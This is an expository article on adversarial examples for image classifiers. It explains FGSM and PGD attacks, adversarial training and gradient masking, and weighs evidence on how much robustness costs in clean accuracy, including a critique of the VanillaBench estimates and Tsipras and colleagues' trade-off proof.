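# Adversarial Training and Gradient Masking: The Cost in Clean Accuracy and the Failures Under Stronger Attacks

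## The argument against complete defenses, and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. With images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Changing each value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label the panda a gibbon.

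Researchers have since proposed many defenses that try to give altered images their correct label. A common argument against them is that they make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and that stronger attacks defeat them anyway. On this view, researchers should work on something else, usually detecting altered images and rejecting them. The standard examples of the criticized defenses are adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it, and gradient masking, which leaves an attacker without useful gradients (the derivatives used to decide which way to change each pixel). How much of this argument is right depends largely on what "stronger" and "defeat" mean, and both words depend on a few other definitions.

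Most of the evidence concerns convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small learned filters, combine local patterns into larger ones and output a score for each class. CIFAR-10, the most common test set in this field, holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes, and ImageNet has much larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes. Older papers also use MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits.

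### What the attacker may change and know

A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model and its defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, calls for the threat model to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats failure to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works as a severe flaw. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), illustrates the precision required with a defense against white-box attacks whose perturbations are smaller than 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Anyone trying to refute that defense has to stay within those limits.

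The size limit is the perturbation budget, ε. Write $\delta$ for the change to the image, with one entry $\delta_i$ per pixel value. Two ways of measuring it dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε is the most that any single value may change, and all of them may change by that much at once. A typical budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move every value by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by 127. Neither norm models human sight well. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the ℓ∞ limit as a natural stand-in for "looks the same"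 and left better notions of similarity to later research.

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of its defense. A black-box attacker knows none of these and can only query the model or attack a substitute. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes black-box attackers who can send queries from those who cannot. Attackers who cannot send queries can still use a transfer attack, in which they train their own model, make adversarial examples on it and use them against the target. This can work because examples that fool one network often fool another. An attacker may also know the classifier without knowing the defense, or the reverse. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defense is called an adaptive attack.

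### Why small changes add up

It seems odd that eight brightness levels should matter. A linear classifier shows how they can. Suppose a model computes the score $s = w^\top x + b$ and labels the image "ship" when the score is positive. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. The attacker can choose the sign of every $\delta_i$ separately, so the most damaging choice moves each value by the full ε against the sign of its weight, and every term then pushes the same way:

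$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |w^\top \delta| = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 3,072 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, this comes to 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. Each input contributes only 0.0003 on average. But if the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 0.5 (a 62% probability of "ship") drops to −0.46 (39%), and the label changes.

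Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the terms mostly cancel. With all weights of size 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the attack's. Training on random noise therefore protects only weakly against attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with random noise of the attack's full size on every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples.

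They also tried the linear case directly, with a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on adversarial ones at ε = 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. (That is a large budget, though people can still read such digits without difficulty.)

Their further claim, that deep networks fail because they too behave almost linearly, has much weaker support. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and compute a linear function within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many such regions, more than lines in random directions tend to cross. This is hard to reconcile with a network that is linear near the image. The sum above explains how a model can be fragile without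 unusual curvature, but why deep networks in particular are fragile is still disputed.

### FGSM and PGD

To attack a network rather than a linear score, the attacker replaces the weights $w$ with a gradient. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, tells the attacker how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

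$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This single step is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation for logistic regression, but only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$, and the loss may be nonlinear over the full step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

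$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Mądry and colleagues start the search from a random point within the budget and may restart it many times. (An older attack, the Basic Iterative Method, is the same thing started from the clean image.) For the ℓ∞ norm the projection works pixel by pixel. Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks*, write it out, and on a scale from 0 to 255 it reads

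$$\Pi(x')_i = \min\{255,\; x_i + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \epsilon,\; x'_i\}\}.$$

Suppose ε is 8 levels, $\alpha$ is 2, and the random start has already shifted the image slightly. One PGD step then updates three pixel values as follows.

| Original value | Permitted range | Current value | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 to 108 | 107 | + | 109 | 108 |
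| 3 | 0 to 11 | 1 | − | −1 | 0 |
| 200 | 192 to 208 | 195 | + | 197 | 197 |

The first value reaches the limit set by the budget, and the second reaches 0, the lowest possible brightness. The third is still below its original value because the random start put it there, and later steps will raise it as long as its gradient stays positive. The attacker now computes the gradient at the new image and repeats the step. If the gradient had the same signs at the clean image, FGSM would have moved the three values to 108, 0 and 208 in a single step.

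With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε. Defenders also use PGD. In Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training, they seek the weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can reach, and use PGD to estimate that loss.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy, which some papers call standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. For a classifier $f$ and $N$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the exact definition is

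$$\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

No change at all is one of the permitted changes, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation. Checking them all is computationally intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out, so researchers run an attack and count the correctly classified images for which it finds no adversarial example. If a model classifies 8,700 of 10,000 clean images correctly and PGD finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of those 8,700, the measured robust accuracy is 47%. If a second attack then finds adversarial examples for 300 of the remaining 4,700, the figure falls to 44%. Further attacks can't raise it, because one adversarial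 example is enough to show that the model isn't robust on that image. A failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so every robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true one.

Weak attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reported an ℓ2 robust accuracy for one adversarially trained MNIST network that was more than 22 percentage points below the figure from a version of PGD. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and used it to re-test published defenses. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in every case but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03%. These results did not require tailoring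 the attacks to each defense, which suggests that much of the early optimism came from weak testing.

### The argument in premises

The term "complete defense" comes from Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. Their survey groups defenses by whether they modify the training or the input, modify the network itself, or add an external model. Within the last two groups, it distinguishes complete defenses, which aim to let the network do its original task on adversarial examples (for a classifier, predicting the right label), from "detection only" methods, which flag suspect inputs so that the system can reject them. It lists gradient masking as a complete defense, along with defensive distillation, a well-known form of gradient masking. The survey puts adversarial training under modified training, where it does not make this distinction,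 but adversarial training fits the definition because it aims at correct labels.

With that term in place, the argument goes:

1. Complete defenses lower clean accuracy.
2. Stronger attacks break complete defenses.
3. So protection has to come from something else, usually detection.

Authors tend to use this argument in an introduction to justify a detector, though they emphasise different premises. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* relies on the second premise, turning to detection because more powerful adversaries succeed against most defenses that attempt correct classification, while provable methods require too much computation and guarantee too little. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) name adversarial training and gradient masking as the two main ways of making adversarial examples harder to compute, and argue from a history of broken defenses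 that preventing such examples may be impossible in practice. They propose planting deliberate weaknesses in a network so that an attacker's search ends at a place the defender can recognise, but concede that attacks tailored to the scheme weaken it. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), which deals with particle-physics data, relies more on the first premise, reporting that adversarial training can reduce performance on clean events, whereas a detector gave more robustness and discarded a negligible amount of training data.

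Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require that detectors do better than complete defenses, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already reported attacks that defeated all ten of the detectors it examined. The two approaches can also be combined. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 network improved the detector built on it.

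The two premises are also independent. A defense can reduce clean accuracy without failing under stronger attacks, or fail without reducing it, so evidence for one premise does not support the other, and a result about one defense is weak evidence about another. Kurakin and colleagues write that some defenses seriously reduce clean accuracy, but their example is a shallow radial basis function network, an older design that has little to do with adversarial training or gradient masking. Early evidence even suggested that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples cut a network's error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. MNIST is an easy data set and FGSM a weak attack, so this result does not show that adversarial training preserves accuracy on photographs, but it does contradict the claim that every defense reduces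 clean accuracy.

The second premise is also ambiguous, because a "stronger attack" may be a better search within the same threat model or may simply have a larger budget. Adversarial training is meant to provide robustness only within the chosen ε, and a large enough budget reduces any classifier to random guessing. Shan and colleagues nevertheless count it against adversarial training that adversarial examples outside ε can overcome it. Only a better search within the stated budget refutes a defense's robustness claim. Even then, the size of the drop matters, since a fall from 47% to 44% means the defense's robustness was overstated, while a fall from 47% to zero means it had none.

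## Adversarial training step by step, and what it costs on clean images

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's average loss on its training images small. Adversarial training uses the same images and the same loss function, but it averages the worst loss that an attacker could cause on each image. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

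The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images $x$ and labels $y$, which in practice come from the training set. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the budget, whichever attack someone tried. Since checking every perturbation is intractable, training uses the worst one that a particular attack finds.

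### One training iteration

With Mądry and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 (a budget of 8 brightness levels), one iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Shift every pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD for seven steps of 2 levels each, raising the loss on every image.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original, correct labels, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
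5. Throw the perturbed images away. The next time an image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point and faces a slightly different network.

Because training returns to each image many times, Mądry and colleagues run the attack only once per visit, without restarts. They update the weights using only the attacked images, which they generate from the clean ones.

A linear model with two inputs shows how step 4 differs from ordinary training. Suppose both weights are 1, the bias is 0 and the correct label is "ship". The inputs are 0.50 and 0.02, measured from average brightness so that they can be negative, and ε is 0.03. The worst perturbation lowers both inputs by 0.03. Logistic regression changes each weight by the product of the learning rate (here 1), the input and the probability the model gives to the wrong label.

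| Training image | Input 1 | Input 2 | Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.02 | +0.186 | +0.007 |
| Attacked | 0.47 | −0.01 | +0.182 | −0.004 |

The strong first input gains almost the same weight in ordinary and adversarial training. The faint second input gains a little weight in ordinary training but loses a little in adversarial training, because an attacker with this budget can reverse its sign.

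It isn't obvious that step 4 improves the objective at all. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, and the update ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, supplies the justification. If the loss is smooth and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ is the worst one, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

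In other words, treating the worst perturbation as fixed does no harm when the change in the weights is very small. Real networks violate both conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds a local maximum that may not be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that PGD's answer can be treated as the true maximum for an attacker confined to a smaller region around it. The second reply weakens the guarantee considerably, because it then covers only perturbations in that smaller region and not a worse one that PGD missed elsewhere. Their better evidence is that the loss on attacked training images fell consistently during training.

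### The strength of the attack and the size of the network

So does PGD usually miss something worse? Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations it reached lay far apart, at nearly right angles to one another, but their losses were all very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledge that PGD may miss an isolated worse point. Still, the later record is fairly kind to them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that re-tests robust models with AutoAttack, gives their CIFAR-10 model 44.04%, less than two points below the 45.8% that they had measured with 20-step PGD. (The two clean accuracies differ slightly, so the tested copies may not be identical.)

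A weak inner attack gives a completely different result. Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers) in three ways: normally, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. Accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set, with ε = 8/255, were:

| Network | Training images | Clean | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
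| Simple | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks did better on FGSM examples than on clean images, which is suspicious because a real attack doesn't make images easier to classify. FGSM produces a narrow set of perturbations, and the networks had learned to handle only those. They had no robustness against PGD and still lost about five points of clean accuracy. The problem is less severe at smaller budgets, because the loss is often close to linear across the allowed range, and FGSM then finds a point close to the one PGD would find.

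Network capacity matters because a robust classifier must keep a whole box around each training image, extending ε in every direction, on the correct side of its decision boundary. A boundary that fits between all the boxes may have to be far more complicated than one that only separates the images. The smallest MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues tried, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn to classify digits in ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples.

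The table shows a milder version of the same effect. The wide network has ten times as many filters per layer as the simple one. The extra width added 2.5 points of clean accuracy in ordinary training and 7.9 in PGD training, so the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training fell from 13.3 points in the simple network to 7.9 in the wide one. The loss therefore depends on the size of the network as well as on the budget.

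The last row of the table is the best-known early result for this defense, from 2017. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, PGD training caused the wide network to make 790 more errors on clean images, raising its error rate from 4.8% to 12.7%. Under 20-step PGD, it classified 4,580 images correctly, roughly half of those it got right when clean, compared with 350 for the normally trained network. On MNIST, with the much larger budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. They described the CIFAR-10 robustness as significant but far from satisfactory. The best entry in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

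### The extra computation

For each batch, ordinary training runs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient for the weights. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass to compute the gradient for the pixels, which takes about the same amount of computation. An attack of $K$ steps therefore multiplies the computation by roughly $K + 1$, or about 11 for a 10-step attack. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of up to 128. Going through all of them once takes 391 forward-and-backward passes in ordinary training and 4,301 with a 10-step attack.

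Measured training times are slightly shorter than the formula predicts. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with a 7-step attack, about seven times as long, where the formula predicts eight. On CIFAR-100 they tried two attack lengths, and each attack step added about 620 minutes in both cases. If each step also adds a constant amount of time on CIFAR-10, training with a 10-step attack would take about 7,400 minutes, or a little over five days, compared with 13 hours for ordinary training. Newer hardware shortens all of these times but leaves the ratio about the same.

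The extra computation was a bigger problem on ImageNet. According to Shafahi and colleagues, one group had used 53 graphics processors for adversarial training and another 128. Their own method adds almost no computation for the attack, because the backward pass that produces the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the pixels, and they update both at once. They repeat each batch several times in a row to give each image several attack steps, and make fewer passes through the data to compensate. With eight repeats, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes. The network reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for the conventional 7-step version. ImageNet training took about two days on four processors.

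*Free* training was soon overtaken. *Fast is better than free* (2020) went back to FGSM, the attack that had failed so badly in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, and started it from a random point within the budget. Its conclusion is that this can be just as effective as PGD training, with robust CIFAR-10 networks in minutes and ImageNet networks in hours. That directly contradicts Shafahi and colleagues, who had written a year earlier that training on single-step attacks, even with a random start, protects only against other single-step attacks. RobustBench's independent tests support the newer claim, at least for the particular network on its list:

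| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| "Free" (Shafahi and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| FGSM with a random start (*Fast is better than free*) | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |

"Free" training did better under 20-step PGD but falls behind under AutoAttack, though only by about 2.6 points. Better engineering has therefore largely solved the problem of extra computation, but none of these shortcuts recovers the lost clean accuracy.

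### Clean accuracy against the budget

The clearest way to measure that loss is to train the same network with and without attacks and change nothing else. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) did this at several attack budgets in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a fairly small residual network that reached 92.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. To test whether accuracy on clean images falls merely because the network never trains on any, they also tried filling half of each batch with clean images.

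| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, attacked images only | Clean accuracy, half clean | Robust accuracy, attacked images only | Robust accuracy, half clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

At 2/255 the loss is 2.6 points, and at 8/255 it is 12.6. Mixing in clean images does help, but at the largest budget the 5.2 points of clean accuracy that come back cost 4.4 points of robust accuracy. Even the mixed network remains 7.5 points below the ordinary one, so the missing clean images account for only part of the loss. (How much a lost point of robustness matters compared with a gained point of accuracy depends on how often the system will face an attacker, which no benchmark can settle.)

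Training against a stronger inner attack also lowers clean accuracy, even at a fixed perturbation budget. Shafahi and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100 with attacks of zero, two and seven steps. Clean accuracy fell from 78.84% to 67.94% and then to 59.87%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from zero to 17.08% and then to 22.76%. Going from two steps to seven raised robust accuracy by 5.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 8.1 points.

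### VanillaBench: the loss across 186 models

Controlled pairs like these are rare. Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, so a reader who sees "84% clean accuracy" can't tell whether the defense cost two points or ten. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the missing difference for all 186 defended models that RobustBench listed in four tracks, each of which fixes a data set, a norm and a budget. The measure is simply

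$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = \text{clean accuracy of the robust model} - \text{accuracy of a normal reference model},$$

so a negative value is a loss.

The size of the gap depends on which normal model is used as the reference. Bunzel took the best normal model, the median model and the median of the top ten from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, each with and without models marked as using additional training data. The other two references are the best normal model up to the year in which the robust one appeared, and the published accuracy of the same or a similar architecture after normal training. The table gives mean values, with gaps in percentage points.

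| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best normal model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
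| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The gap to the best normal model is larger because that model differs from the robust ones in many ways besides being trained without attacks. It reaches 99.50% on CIFAR-10, while the wide residual networks that dominate the robust list reach only about 95% or 96% even with normal training. About four of the 12 points on the first track are therefore due to the choice of architecture. Comparing only with normal models of the same year or earlier barely changes the gap (−11.92 instead of −12.01), since the best normal models on CIFAR-10 were already above 99% by 2019.

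On ImageNet, the comparison restricted to models without additional data still includes CoCa, the best reference at 91.00%, even though its developers pretrained it on an enormous collection of captioned and labelled images. The filter ought to narrow the gap, but it doesn't work as intended. Bunzel warns that the site's label for additional data is imperfect.

The architecture-matched gap is the relevant one for the claim that complete defenses lower clean accuracy, though someone choosing a classifier for a product might care about the gap to the best model available. The architecture-matched gap is negative for nearly every model. Bunzel found two exceptions, with gains of 0.40 points on the ℓ2 track and 0.39 on ImageNet. Individual losses on the largest track range from 0.11 to 15.76 points. The ℓ2 track has the smallest mean loss, which fits its weaker threat model.

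The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The ten most robust models on that track still trail the best normal model by an average of 13.06 points.

### How far to trust these gaps

VanillaBench is a single-author preprint, and some of its figure captions contradict its tables. One caption says every robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 64% or lower, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The tables are more reliable, since their extreme values match RobustBench's entries.

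A more serious weakness is how Bunzel matched the models to normal accuracies. Of the 186 models, 184 have a reference, but 94 of these references are proxies, taken from a related architecture because nobody had published a normal accuracy for the model's own. For example, Bunzel assigns WideResNet-70-16, a very large network popular in this field, the accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. On CIFAR-10 the proxies barely change the result, since the exact matches give nearly the same mean.

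Bunzel appears to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy in a CIFAR-100 comparison. Bunzel places a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies that the proxy scored 95.34%. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), the source for the proxy, WideResNet-40-8, reports a 4.66% error for it on CIFAR-10, which is an accuracy of 95.34%, and gives no CIFAR-100 result for it. If the proxy were the same paper's WideResNet-28-10, which scores 79.50% on CIFAR-100, the gap would be 4.4 points.

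It is unclear how many of the track's 28 proxy matches share the mistake, but the mean of −17.47 is probably too large a drop. The ten exact matches average −13.96, which is more trustworthy but comes from a small sample. The drop can also be larger, as in Shafahi and colleagues' controlled comparison on CIFAR-100, where training against the 7-step attack lowered clean accuracy by 19 points.

Even when the architectures match exactly, different people trained the networks in different ways. VanillaBench lists a normally trained WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0% on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists another with the same architecture at 94.78%. The 1.2-point difference is about a sixth of the measured loss. For many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel chose weights from an older training recipe over those from an improved one, which makes the normal networks look weaker and the loss smaller.

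The difference in training data also biases the comparison, probably in the same direction. Many of the newer robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on millions of additional synthetic images, and the current leader used 300 million. The matched normal networks had only the standard training set. They might do better with the same additional images, in which case the measured gap would understate how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy when both networks have the same data.

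The list also includes models that aren't really comparable. On the largest CIFAR-10 track, RobustBench has a small network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness and 44.73% clean accuracy, and four defenses with around 91% clean accuracy but less than 2% accuracy under attack. Those four make the average loss in clean accuracy look smaller, but the small network has the opposite effect, so removing all five would only change the mean clean accuracy from 87.49% to 87.79%.

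Better baselines are feasible. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov, 2022) compared the filters of 71 RobustBench models with those of networks with the same architectures trained without any robust method. Measuring clean accuracy on such pairs, trained with the same data and otherwise the same recipe, would remove most of these doubts.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimates already agree reasonably well. The exact matches lose 7.9 points of clean accuracy on average, as did Mądry and colleagues' wide network in a direct comparison. Smaller networks lose more, 12.6 points in Tsipras and colleagues' test and 13.3 in Mądry and colleagues'. So the first premise of the argument against complete defenses holds for adversarial training on photographs, at the budgets researchers normally use. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 averages also show a loss, but its size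 is much less certain.

### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

Goodfellow and colleagues found early on that training on FGSM examples slightly improved accuracy on clean digits, which may look like an exception to all this. Tsipras and colleagues found a condition under which we should expect such improvements. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. For each size, they compared clean accuracy after ordinary training with clean accuracy after adversarial training at several ℓ2 budgets.

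With few training images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. Training with ℓ∞ attacks gave a similar pattern.

Their explanation starts from data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images (mirrored or shifted, for instance) to teach a network what to ignore. Adversarial examples are the most confusing altered copies available within the budget. A network trained on only a handful of 7s can easily learn accidental features of those particular digits, and adversarial training discourages that. With plenty of 7s, the data already rule out most of these features, so the network needs the extra constraint less. But the constraint still applies, and it now also keeps the network from using faint patterns that do help predict the label.

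This account also fits the weaker effect on photographs, if ignoring small pixel changes helps less with recognising a bird than with reading a digit. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility.

The effect on clean accuracy depends on the budget as well as the number of training images. On the full MNIST training set, Tsipras and colleagues' network had 99.31% clean accuracy after ordinary training, 99.36% after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and 97.37% with a budget of 0.3. The gain at the smaller budget is five images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance, while the loss at the larger one is 194. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest ℓ∞ budget they tried, two brightness levels, reduced clean accuracy when the network trained on the full data set.

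In these experiments, the loss in clean accuracy appeared only once the training set was large, which suggests that a shortage of training images isn't the whole reason for it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for one artificial classification task, clean and robust accuracy conflict even with unlimited data.

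## Why robustness can lower clean accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training has to lower clean accuracy. There may be no classifier that is both accurate and robust on photographs. If there is one, training sets may be too small to find it, current training methods may miss it, or the usual definition of robustness may lead training to a different one. More data or better training could remove the loss if such a classifier exists, but not otherwise.

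### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which the conflict is certain. There are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

The first feature usually equals the label. Each of the others is normally distributed, with a mean shifted very slightly towards the label and a standard deviation of 1, so it is nearly pure noise.

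With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature.

An attacker can now change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The first feature only moves from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, and keeps its sign.

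| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Sign of the first feature | 95% | 95% |

Could a cleverer combination of the features get close to 99% on both? Tsipras and colleagues prove that it can't. For any classifier at all, if ε is at least $2\eta$,

$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

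With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

The proof is easiest to follow with counts. Among 10,000 clean inputs, the first feature contradicts the weak features about 500 times. A classifier that always follows the first feature gets those 500 wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get 400 of them right by following the weak features, which is 80% of the contradictions, assuming it makes no mistakes on the other inputs.

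The attacker then shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ against the label. This turns $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ into $\mathcal{N}(-\eta y, 1)$, which is the distribution of the other class, so no classifier can detect the attack. The first feature now contradicts the weak features on 9,500 inputs. The classifier still follows the weak features in 80% of these contradictions, which is now the wrong choice, so it gets only 1,900 of them right. On the other 500 inputs, all the evidence points to the wrong class. Accuracy under attack is therefore 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%. Making mistakes on inputs without a contradiction doesn't help, because it lowers clean accuracy more and raises robust accuracy less than following the first feature equally often in contradictions.

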